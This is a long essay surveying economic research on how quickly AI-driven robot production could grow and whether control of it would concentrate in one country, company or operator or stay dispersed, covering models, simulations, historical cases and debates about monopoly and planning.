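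Each doubling of the robot stock would then take less time, because if makers learn to build a robot with half the effort, the stock can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper with experience, so they use figures from elsewhere. Costs across the economy have halved after about three doublings of production, and costs in chemicals after anywhere from one to ten. Computer chip costs halved after only a fifth of a doubling, but chips are a famous exception. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after one to five doublings.

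The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see assemble larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the same of machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. They also extrapolate the cost curves to 100 trillion humanoid robots, the number that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. Depending on the curve, each doubling would then take a few days, a few hours or less than a second. Doubling in less than a second is absurd for a factory, which suggests that these curves cannot hold over such a range.

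### An estimate from industry tables

Binder reaches a similar first doubling time with much more detailed data. The American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one uses. The entry for aluminium, for example, covers ore, electricity and machining. In the technical series behind his essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes that free robots or AI replace every worker and that the economy reinvests all its output. The maximum growth rate is then the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together without any running short of another's products.

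With the production methods of 2017, that rate doubles output about once a year. Including the cost of the robots and computer chips changes little, and even with construction delays the doubling time is well under two years. If people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology and no AI beyond human level, so his result does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

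The two estimates' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method. Both estimates also start from what American industry can produce with its existing equipment and assume that machines can take over all the work. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses make an industrial explosion look possible but show little about how likely it is.

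Binder also expects a slow start. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more are scarce. If AGI arrived now, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot makers would go from building almost no machines to building tens of millions within a few years, while investors outbid everyone else for equipment and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might employ more people than before.

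### Why acceleration favours the leader

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's stock of robots and factories takes a year to double at first, and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. A rival starts with the same stock one year later and follows the same path.

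| Years since the leader started | Leader's stock | Rival's stock | Gap with acceleration | Gap if every doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4.5 | 64 | 16 | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 5.25 | 512 | about 45 | about 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The rival is always exactly one year behind. Its relative position worsens because the leader fits more and more doublings into that year.

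Growth in the example must slow within six years, because the same rule would otherwise give the leader infinitely many robots by then. The example also assumes that each side learns only from the machines it builds itself. If the rival could always use the leader's latest designs, both would grow at the same pace from the moment the rival started, and the ratio between them would stay at 2 to 1. Whether the leader pulls away therefore depends heavily on how easily rivals can copy its designs.

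### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson applies this reasoning to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone, and gives two arguments.

The first argument is about accelerating growth. Two countries that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size. In Davidson's simple model of a fully automated economy, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the rate.

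He also measures the lead in years. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate. If it kept that 14-year lead once output doubled every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead, and its economy would be 128 times the size of the other's.

The second argument is that a leader could take resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the first country able to build solar collectors throughout space might claim almost all the energy in the solar system. If countries instead claimed space in proportion to the size of their economies, no country's share would grow, but an existing lead would become permanent. On Earth, a leader must eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others can then catch up, but they could not if the leader had already taken the resources they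 needed.

Davidson adds that the first argument requires the leader to produce more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter, and if the countries producing the rest traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could pass one half through its lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

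His precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent to 8 percent, between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72 percent. But Britain's rise took 400 years and ended at only 8 percent, so the comparison gives little reason to expect any country to produce more than half of world output.

The leader must also accept losses for a while if it cuts off trade. No country makes everything an advanced economy needs, and advanced chips alone depend on specialised firms in several countries. The leader would have to rebuild that production at home. Davidson thinks it might accept the losses if its output were doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover.

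Finally, the leader must stop others from copying its technology, which is the step Davidson is least certain about. Companies would want to sell robots and AI services abroad, and buyers could take the robots apart to copy them. The government would have to block many profitable sales, at a cost to its own citizens. Davidson sees two likely reasons for a government to do so. A small group might seize power and aim for economic dominance, or a bloc of allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

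This last condition makes the argument less useful for explaining central control. A government that can decide what every company may sell abroad already has much of the control that rapid growth was supposed to produce. Without such a government, a leading country might own most of the world's robots and still have dozens of competing operators.

### The dispute over copying, factories and companies

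In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, someone who had worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, thought Davidson had overrated rivals' ability to catch up by copying the leader. The commenter argued that spies and engineers who take products apart work at human speed. If the leader advanced a hundred times faster than usual, its rivals would still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by the time they succeeded. Leaks would also dwindle as AI systems replaced the people who knew the secrets.

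Davidson replied that rivals would have capable AI too, and that copying a robot should be easier than inventing one. The commenter had assumed that only the leader would have superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries could use American systems, or Chinese ones about six months behind. Davidson then conceded that six months might be a huge advantage in a very fast intelligence explosion, comparable to having a thousand times more researchers who each think four times faster. He still thought others could catch up if AI software stopped improving while the industrial explosion still had years to run. Their disagreement is about how much of the physical build-out would happen while only the leader had the best AI. RAND, an American research institute, has separately examined whether early leads last.

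Davidson also expects much of the build-out to happen abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn more by advising German manufacturers than by waiting for new factories at home. Germany would then make the robots, and its government could tax them even if the profits went to America. The commenter compared such factories to the mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and India, where having local industry did not give local people control. The commenter agreed that host countries would collect a substantial share if the leading country let them tax, but said it might not.

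Suppliers might also have bargaining power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested it could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter thought a company with superhuman AI could hire away ASML's staff, buy from its suppliers or take it over. Davidson answered that ASML had built its factories with many years' worth of parts from those suppliers, so bypassing ASML would take months the leader could not spare.

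Economic dominance might also not bring political dominance. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will there because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but thought that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology that could disable another country's nuclear forces.

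To pull away, a single company would have to grow much faster than a country, because it would start much smaller. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1 percent of world output today. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals will match its AI nine months later, its capital must double every month to overtake the rest of the world's before then. Davidson expected doublings to take about a year at first, and so thought the company would probably fall short.

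A commenter pointed out that the first doubling could take about 2.4 months if later ones got steadily faster. Davidson also came to think that he had started counting from too early a point, because the company would have much better AI at the end of an intelligence explosion than at the beginning. He raised his estimate of the company's chances but still thought it was unlikely to succeed. Unlike a country's leaders, a company's managers can refuse sales that would help a rival without first having to take control of a government. A company is also closer than a country to being the single operator of a global system, so it fits the scenario better, although it is less likely to pull away.

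### When nobody needs workers

Owning most of the machines could give the owners power over people because they, and perhaps the state, would no longer need anyone's work. Large undertakings have always required the cooperation of many people. The American project to build the atomic bomb employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, even with a million robots, needs about 1.5 million people. A workforce that large can strike, leave or refuse to do something it finds wrong. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, argues that strikes and uprisings would have no force if machines did all economic and military work.

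Governments benefit from keeping citizens healthy and educated, because productive workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A ruler with oil money can neglect schools and ignore protests without becoming poorer, and AI could let many more governments do the same. Binder makes the same comparison and adds that a state with automated weapons would no longer need its citizens as soldiers. But the effect of oil depends on the political system a country had before finding it. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

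80,000 Hours illustrates the process with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under one secret council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict disaster, and the attempt fails. By 2035, the company's executives could openly take control but don't need to.

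Robots hardly appear in this story. The American economy triples by 2035, which means it doubles about every four years if growth is counted from 2029. Apex gains its power through tax revenue and advice, long before anyone has outgrown the rest of the world. If the story is plausible, a slow industrial explosion would offer little protection against a company gaining power this way. But the story is fiction, and its merger goes through only because almost everyone relies on advice from the two companies that want to merge.

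People could lose the leverage that comes from being able to withhold their labor and still live better than before. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who study growth under advanced AI, find that full automation of production would sharply raise growth and lower workers' share of income. Wages could fall, but they could also rise, because a small share of a vastly larger total may still be more than workers earn today.

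Workers' leverage might grow before it disappeared. If machines did 19 of the 20 tasks in building a factory, the people who did the last one could halt construction by refusing to work. Their position would be strong unless the owners could easily replace them, and many unemployed people would be available.

### Tasks, materials and customers

Robots may lag far behind AI that works on a screen, because handling objects is easy for people but hard for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a worked example in which AI has enough computing power for mental work after 11.5 years but not for physical work until year 92. The inputs are assumptions, and the delay is long partly because computing power grows by only about 20 percent a year in the example. Davidson and Hadshar say that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly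 every two years, and at that pace the example would give about 53 years for physical work.

Binder expects hardly any delay. He thinks AI that could do every remote job would already have the skills to operate machinery. Methods developed for language and images have since proved useful for robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes. Humanoid robots are still mostly on trial in factories, so neither view has been tested. A long delay would greatly weaken the case for a runaway leader, because a few months' lead in AI would matter little if rivals had decades to catch up before robots could do the physical work.

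A few tasks that are hard to automate could also hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat every task as essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total production finite. In their baseline simulation, growth eventually explodes, but output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060. They warn that their numbers are very preliminary and will change.

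Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. His argument also covers only factories, which can multiply without the singing and child care that Jones and Tonetti include in total production.

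However, a limit at twentyfold would make a large difference to the contest. In the doubling example, the leader reaches 20 times its starting stock after about three years and eight months. The rival then has about six times its own starting stock, so the leader is ahead by roughly 3 to 1. The rival could keep growing while the leader waited for a way around the limit.

Raw materials are another possible constraint. Binder calculates that mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth little. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of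 both metals as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. A shortage of one material that robots need could limit growth even if mining as a whole is a small share of output.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises a different objection, that growth depends on demand for the output. A pizzeria can become more efficient with every pizza it makes, but eventually its customers would rather have hamburgers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The foundation expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a while, but doubts that growth could be sustained at 30 percent a year. Its argument applies best to an economy that serves consumers. Binder notes that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times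 today's physical output, so consumer demand could support several doublings of output. A government that wanted weapons or dominance could also keep ordering machines after consumers had enough.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine such counterarguments and judge most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The questions they leave open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

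### Governments and voters

Binder accepts that governments will slow the spread of robots but doubts that they could stop it. If one American state banned automated factories, a neighbouring state could welcome them and collect the revenue, and countries would have the same incentive. Restrictions could even change who leads. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still become industrially dominant.

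Rules can change who benefits from the machines without stopping them. For example, a government could tax the owners of robots heavily and pay the proceeds to everyone. A factory is much harder to move than software, and the government where it stands can tax it, inspect it or refuse it power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that ordinary regulation might be enough to share out the gains, because voters, journalists and most people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration and have reason to resist it.

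Voters would have to secure such arrangements while politicians still depended on their support. Once a few companies paid most of the taxes, they could threaten to expand elsewhere. Elections might also be too infrequent to keep up with an economy that doubled in size between them. But in the transition Binder describes, several years of shortages and rising prices come before the great abundance, and factories compete for human workers. During those years, people could still bargain with both their votes and their labour.

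## The case that competition and imitation keep control dispersed

Davidson was least sure that a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. People who expect control to stay dispersed think leaders usually fail at this. Once a machine sells well, rivals take it apart, investors back the rivals, and customers soon have several suppliers. Physical work also varies greatly. A machine that picks strawberries has little in common with one that unloads lorries or inspects sewers, so a small company that understands one of these jobs might beat a much larger one that tries to do them all.

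History offers some support for this view. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article about a RAND study of the same name, claims that commanding technological leads have always eroded, citing Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America and rebuilt the spinning machines there from memory. "Always" is too strong, though, because ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, still has no rival.

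A more recent case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025 to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. The article warns against drawing broad conclusions from this, because a country can catch up in models and still lag in data centres and in how widely its businesses use AI. The warning applies even more to robots, since a company with a perfect copy of Waymo's software would still have no cars, depots or passengers.

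### When an early lead fades

Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two blocs, a leader and a follower, competing in AGI over 20 years. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in the hardware available to run it. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on whether the forces that close the gaps are stronger than those that widen them.

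When hardware is plentiful, the quality gap Q and the use gap U change at these yearly rates (in simplified notation):

- change in Q = aQ + βU
- change in U = ρQ + bU

Here a and b are the rates at which each gap would change by itself. They are negative when rivals catch up, for instance by copying the leader's technology. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, and ρ how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead fades if

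**a + b < 0 and ab > βρ**.

The product βρ represents a loop in which use improves the AI and a better AI gains more users. Suppose each gap would shrink on its own at a rate of 20 percent a year, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than ab, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the gaps double about every seven years. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

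A shortage of hardware holds the leader back at first, because its data centres limit how widely it can use its AI. But a richer leader can also spend more on new data centres, so the shortage may end up protecting its lead. If a is negative, the lead fades when a(c + μ) > βμ, where c is the rate at which the hardware gap would change by itself and μ measures how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and c are −0.15, μ is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.010, so the lead fades slowly, but doubling β would make it grow.

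### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew most of them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead was the kind that dies out. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, the gap was widening in principle, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

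These totals combine two sharply different groups of runs. Sytsma drew *a*, the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. A positive value means that better AI speeds up its own improvement faster than rivals can catch up. About five-eighths of the draws should have been positive, and in this model every such draw makes the lead grow. The runs therefore divide roughly as follows.

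| Quality gap by itself | Runs | Lead dies out | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (a below 0) | about 1,500 | about 840 | about 570 | 82 |
| Grows (a above 0) | about 2,500 | 0 | about 560 | 1,942 |

Extreme dominance appears in roughly one run in 20 when the quality gap tends to close, and in more than three in four when it tends to widen. The overall figure of one half mostly reflects how much of the range lies above zero, so it is not the probability that one bloc will dominate, and Sytsma does not present it as a forecast.

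The lower end of that range comes from evidence on how quickly research results lose value. The upper end comes from forecasts of how much automated AI research would speed up software progress, and it assumes that rivals can copy only three quarters of the leader's speed-up. If they could copy nine tenths, the upper end would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Other modelling choices also favour the leader. For lack of evidence, Sytsma let β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow in about 65 percent of random draws from those ranges, even if both gaps closed at the fastest rates in the study. The model also keeps the pace of catching up constant, although a larger gap leaves followers more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead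 become very large but stay finite.

Fast-moving capital helps the leader in this model, although people who expect dispersal count on it. With a 12-month head start, the gap reached 100-fold in 57 percent of runs when investment responded quickly to productivity and in 46 percent when it responded slowly. Investors back imitators, but they also put money where returns are highest, often with the leader.

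Followers can also try to hold the leader back. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases where technology did not reinforce itself, but in only 12 percent of those where it did. Followers would also have less time to act when technology reinforced itself, since the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years instead of 14.5.

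None of this determines how many operators there would be. Two blocs could stay evenly matched for decades while a single company ran most of the robots in each.

### Many services instead of one general AI

Within a bloc, whether control stays dispersed may depend on what kind of AI people build. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each built for particular tasks, which together could do anything a single AGI could. Engineers already work this way. For example, a driverless car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for seeing, planning, recognising speech and working out what the passenger means. In Drexler's account, some services would develop new ones as new tasks came up, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself.

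Shah expected conflicts of interest to persist in this kind of economy. Its services could have different owners, so a builder could hire a surveying service from one company and a bricklaying robot from another, and replace either if it performed poorly.

But Drexler's argument is about how engineers organise AI, and one company could still own every service. He also points out that N cars that pool their experience gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car falls in the same proportion. He concludes that cars which learned only from their own experience could not compete. Pooling favours large operators, because a fleet of 10,000 cars could record as much driving in one month as a fleet of 1,000 would in ten.

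His example was Tesla, whose later record suggests that the advantage has limits. Tesla has sold millions of cars that can send back recordings, yet Waymo built the largest American robotaxi fleet with a few thousand cars. Sensors and engineering also matter, and data from the ten-thousandth trip down the same street probably improves the driving software very little.

AI has also become less specialised since 2019. One language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, although companies often adapt it for a particular job. In robotics, Google DeepMind and academic partners pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in 2023. A model trained on this data succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than the methods laboratories had developed for their own robots. The partners published the data, so other companies could use it too. General models could make robots'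 software more alike without reducing the number of companies that run robots.

Nor does specialisation guarantee competition. Consumer drones are a specialised product, and one Chinese company, DJI, sells most of them.

### Robots that pay each other

Robots with many different owners would still need to coordinate, and prices could do some of a dispatcher's work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe markets in which AI agents trade with one another on behalf of people and organisations. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. One of their scenarios involves robots:

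1. Robot A needs something done near robot B, and offers to pay B for its time and energy.
2. B has a schedule of its own, so it asks an online agent, C, whether the price is fair or whether a better job is available nearby.
3. C has collected information from many robots, and sells B a summary of it.
4. B accepts the job and rearranges its schedule, or turns it down.

B decides for itself at every step, so no one needs the right to command both robots. This resembles Hayek's account of how people use prices to coordinate their plans. C weakens the case for dispersal because it buys information from everyone and knows more than any of its customers. It sells advice instead of giving orders, but if most robots in a city relied on the same C, C's owner could influence where they went and what their owners charged.

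Tomašev and colleagues worry more about instability and inequality. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and suggest that a separate currency for AI agents could help keep such a crash from spreading to the wider economy. A crash would be harder to contain with robots, because their trades end in physical deliveries. The researchers also cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. An operator with inferior software might lose only a little on each trade, but those losses could add up if its robots made thousands of trades a day.

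The scenario is a possible future, and the researchers do not claim that such a market for robots exists. They do expect that, without deliberate design, a large economy of AI agents will develop closely connected to the human economy. No company or government could separate the two alone.

### How crowded the field is

Robot making is crowded today. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country had more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. It warned that large numbers of very similar robots could squeeze out research and development.

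There is less competition than the number of makers suggests, however, because all those outside the top five together shipped only about 2,400 robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. But the order at the top is still changing quickly. Agibot's share fell sharply after the first half of the year, although its sales probably held steady at 4,500 to 5,000 robots a quarter. If the counts for the two periods are comparable, its rivals' combined quarterly sales rose by about four-fifths. Imitation can reduce a leader's share in this way even when its sales don't fall.

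Newcomers can build on a published robot model instead of developing one from scratch. Physical Intelligence published the weights of its π0 model in February 2025, and the chip company Nvidia released an open model for humanoids, GR00T N1, a month later. Physical Intelligence reported that one to 20 hours of recordings were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Helix, from the American robot maker Figure, are closed. A company that publishes one model can keep its next one private, so free weights may be a generation behind the best.

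For general AI models, that delay has been short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Both have advanced a great deal since, so the gap may have changed. A three-month delay would hardly matter to a farm that wanted a reliable weeding robot, but it could matter enormously in an intelligence explosion, as Davidson conceded about a six-month delay.

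### Many makers, few suppliers

Competing companies often depend on the same suppliers. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, an open model from Google, so companies that adapt π0 also use parts of Google's model. When Nvidia launched a new computer for robots in August 2025, it named Figure, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Amazon's robotics division among the first users. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips using ASML's machines.

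Parts can be a bottleneck too. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths and the strong magnets made from them, which robot motors need. That month Elon Musk told investors that the restrictions had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. One government's export licensing decision could delay competing robot makers in several countries at once.

A supplier's power differs from an operator's. A magnet supplier can prevent a company from building its next thousand robots, but cannot direct the existing ones. A supplier that can withdraw the AI model its customers' robots run on could stop machines already at work, but it loses this power once customers hold the model's weights themselves.

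People who expect dispersal reply that a supplier that abuses its position encourages customers to find another. Japan looked for other suppliers after China cut off its rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japanese companies also redesigned products to use less of them, and the government helped finance an Australian producer. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent, but this took more than a decade. An operator facing a sudden shortage could lose its customers long before a new mine opened.

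### From hundreds of companies to a few

Young industries with many companies often end up with only a few. More than 200 companies made cars in the United States around 1909, but by the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made over 80 percent of the country's cars. The robot industry could follow the same course for similar reasons. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that AI systems cost a lot to develop, cost little to copy and improve with use, which can strengthen the companies that get ahead. Cheap copying also helps imitators, but only if they can get the system's weights.

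Even so, the three carmakers were still separate companies, although so few survivors may not compete hard on price. Their dominance did not last either, as Japanese carmakers won a large part of the American market from the 1970s onwards. Carmakers also sold their cars to millions of people who decided for themselves where to drive, so control over the cars stayed dispersed even though few companies made them. The same applies to robots whose buyers run them independently, but not to robotaxis that a company keeps and directs itself.

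Ride-hailing is a closer comparison. In 2015 China's two largest services, Didi Dache and Kuaidi Dache, merged after spending heavily to win riders from each other, and in 2016 the merged company, now called Didi, bought Uber's Chinese business. Drivers and other companies owned most of the cars, but Didi assigned most of the trips. Smaller services have since won back part of the market through map apps such as Amap, which show passengers several companies' cars at once, but they now rely on those apps to bring them customers.

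## The case that a few answerable operators would be better than many

An industry that ends up with three or four large companies may not give its customers low prices or much choice. Some people conclude that each region would do better with one operator, or very few, as long as they were answerable. An operator is answerable if outsiders can demand reasons for its decisions and replace the managers who made them.

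People reach this view by three arguments, and someone can accept one of them and reject the other two. The cost argument is for a single network in each area, whoever makes the machines. The safety argument is for a small number of companies developing AI. The planning argument goes furthest, since it is for putting much of the economy under public direction.

### One network instead of two

An electricity grid is the standard example of a natural monopoly. Suppose wiring a town of 50,000 households costs $10 million a year, however many use the network, and serving each household costs another $100. One company could supply everyone for $300 per household. If two companies each wired the whole town and got half the customers, they would have to charge $500, because the town would be paying for two sets of wires.

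A private monopolist has little reason to pass this saving on, since it could charge $500 and keep the difference. Governments therefore own such networks or limit what the owner may charge. If a regulator guarantees the company a return on whatever it invests, the company has a reason to build too much. If the regulator fixes a maximum price for several years, the company has a reason to cut costs, but it may neglect maintenance to do so. Public ownership removes the shareholders' interest in high prices, though managers still know more about the costs than the officials supervising them.

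Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, apply this reasoning to the large AI models that companies adapt for many uses. They see a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, because these are costly to train and cheap to copy. They would regulate the producers somewhat like utilities, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. They would also keep the market open to newcomers and stop a monopoly from spreading into the businesses that use its model. Without that last protection, a company that ran a city's delivery robots could open its own shops and deliver its competitors' goods late.

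The monopoly had not formed by late 2025, when open models were still close behind the best closed ones. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier, and many robots may not need a better model.

The comparison with a grid also supports having a single operator for only part of the system. Power stations, unlike the wires, are not a natural monopoly, and many countries let competing generators sell electricity over one grid. In a robot economy, perhaps only the charging stations or the dispatcher would be wasteful to duplicate, and many companies could own the robots.

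Technical change also makes exclusive licences risky. For decades the American telephone monopoly, AT&T, barred customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its lines, until the regulator overruled it in 1968. Robots are changing much faster than telephones did then, so a city that granted one company a 20-year exclusive licence could be protecting an obsolete system for most of that time.

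### Fewer producers, less of a race

Companies that compete to develop AI may release products early and skimp on safety research, because a rival could otherwise release first. A company without rivals can wait without that risk. Vipra and Korinek add that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. Monopolists also tend to sell less at a higher price, which is normally harmful but could be beneficial if the product injures people who didn't buy it.

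A large producer may also bear more of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose that a fatal robot accident would frighten customers away and cost the whole industry $100 million. A company with a fifth of the market would lose about $20 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million to prevent the accident. A monopolist would lose the full $100 million, so it would have a reason to spend the money. But it might lose fewer customers, because they have no other supplier. Neither company would bear the victim's losses unless the law made it pay. Strict liability could also give several competing companies much of the same incentive as a monopolist.

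Vipra and Korinek also describe how concentration could make AI more dangerous. Monopoly profits pay for more computing power and staff, so a dominant company might reach risky capabilities sooner than many poorer ones would. Wide use of a single model also adds the risk that many systems will fail for the same reason. They conclude that both fierce competition and heavy concentration carry serious risks, so they want open markets combined with strict standards.

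These arguments about incentives were made in 2023 about models like the one behind ChatGPT. They would apply more directly to physical work if robots could do any human task soon after AGI arrives, as Korinek (2024) assumes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Even then, the safety case is about who develops the models, and two careful developers could license theirs to hundreds of separate operators.

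### Walmart as a planned economy

Late in life, Oskar Lange thought technology had settled his old dispute with Hayek. He wrote that a computer could solve the equations for a whole economy in less than a second.

In *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued*, an extract from their book *The People's Republic of Walmart*, the socialists Phillips and Rozworski (2019) present Walmart as a working example of large-scale planning. They call the company a villain for its treatment of workers, but admire it as "a vast planned economy". Econlib quotes their claim that planning millions of products "works incredibly well". They want democratic planning because markets supply what is profitable, which is not always what is useful. Fossil fuels sell despite the damage they do, while private companies are reluctant to bring fast internet to the countryside. A profit-seeking robot operator might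 leave out the countryside too.

In *Could Walmart Be a Model for a Socialist Future?*, a review of Phillips and Rozworski's book, Frase asks why a government shouldn't simply nationalise the company. Phillips and Rozworski answer that no existing system could carry on unchanged under new managers. American Affairs doubts that even reform would work, because a company's methods are hard to separate from the aims they were built for. Walmart gives some grounds for this doubt. By Phillips and Rozworski's own account, low wages are at the core of its business, so cheap labour as well as good planning keeps its prices down.

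Walmart also plans inside a market. It learns what goods cost from the prices its suppliers charge, and when it plans badly, its customers shop elsewhere. Its success is therefore weak evidence that planning would work without a market.

### Twelve million goods in a thousand places

Lange's "less than a second" was far too optimistic. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimates how much computing a full plan would need. He treats planning as linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of quantities when resources are limited and every input and output rises in fixed proportion. For the best general methods he knew of, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

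**(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)**,

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits they must respect, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the work grows like n^3.5. Doubling the number of goods then makes the calculation about 11 times as long, and a thousandfold increase makes it about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan that many quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand locations, the plan has 12 billion quantities and takes about a thousand years to calculate. Having the board set only prices, as Lange proposed, would not help, because finding the right prices is as hard as finding the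 plan.

Newer methods have weakened this objection considerably. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, use a method that takes many approximate steps that each need little computation, instead of a few that each need a lot. They tested it on 11 problems with between 125 million and 6.3 billion "nonzeros". Each nonzero links one quantity to one limit, such as the steel that one more tractor requires. On a single machine, the method solved eight of the problems to within 1 percent of the optimum in six days. A leading commercial solver of the type Shalizi had in mind solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

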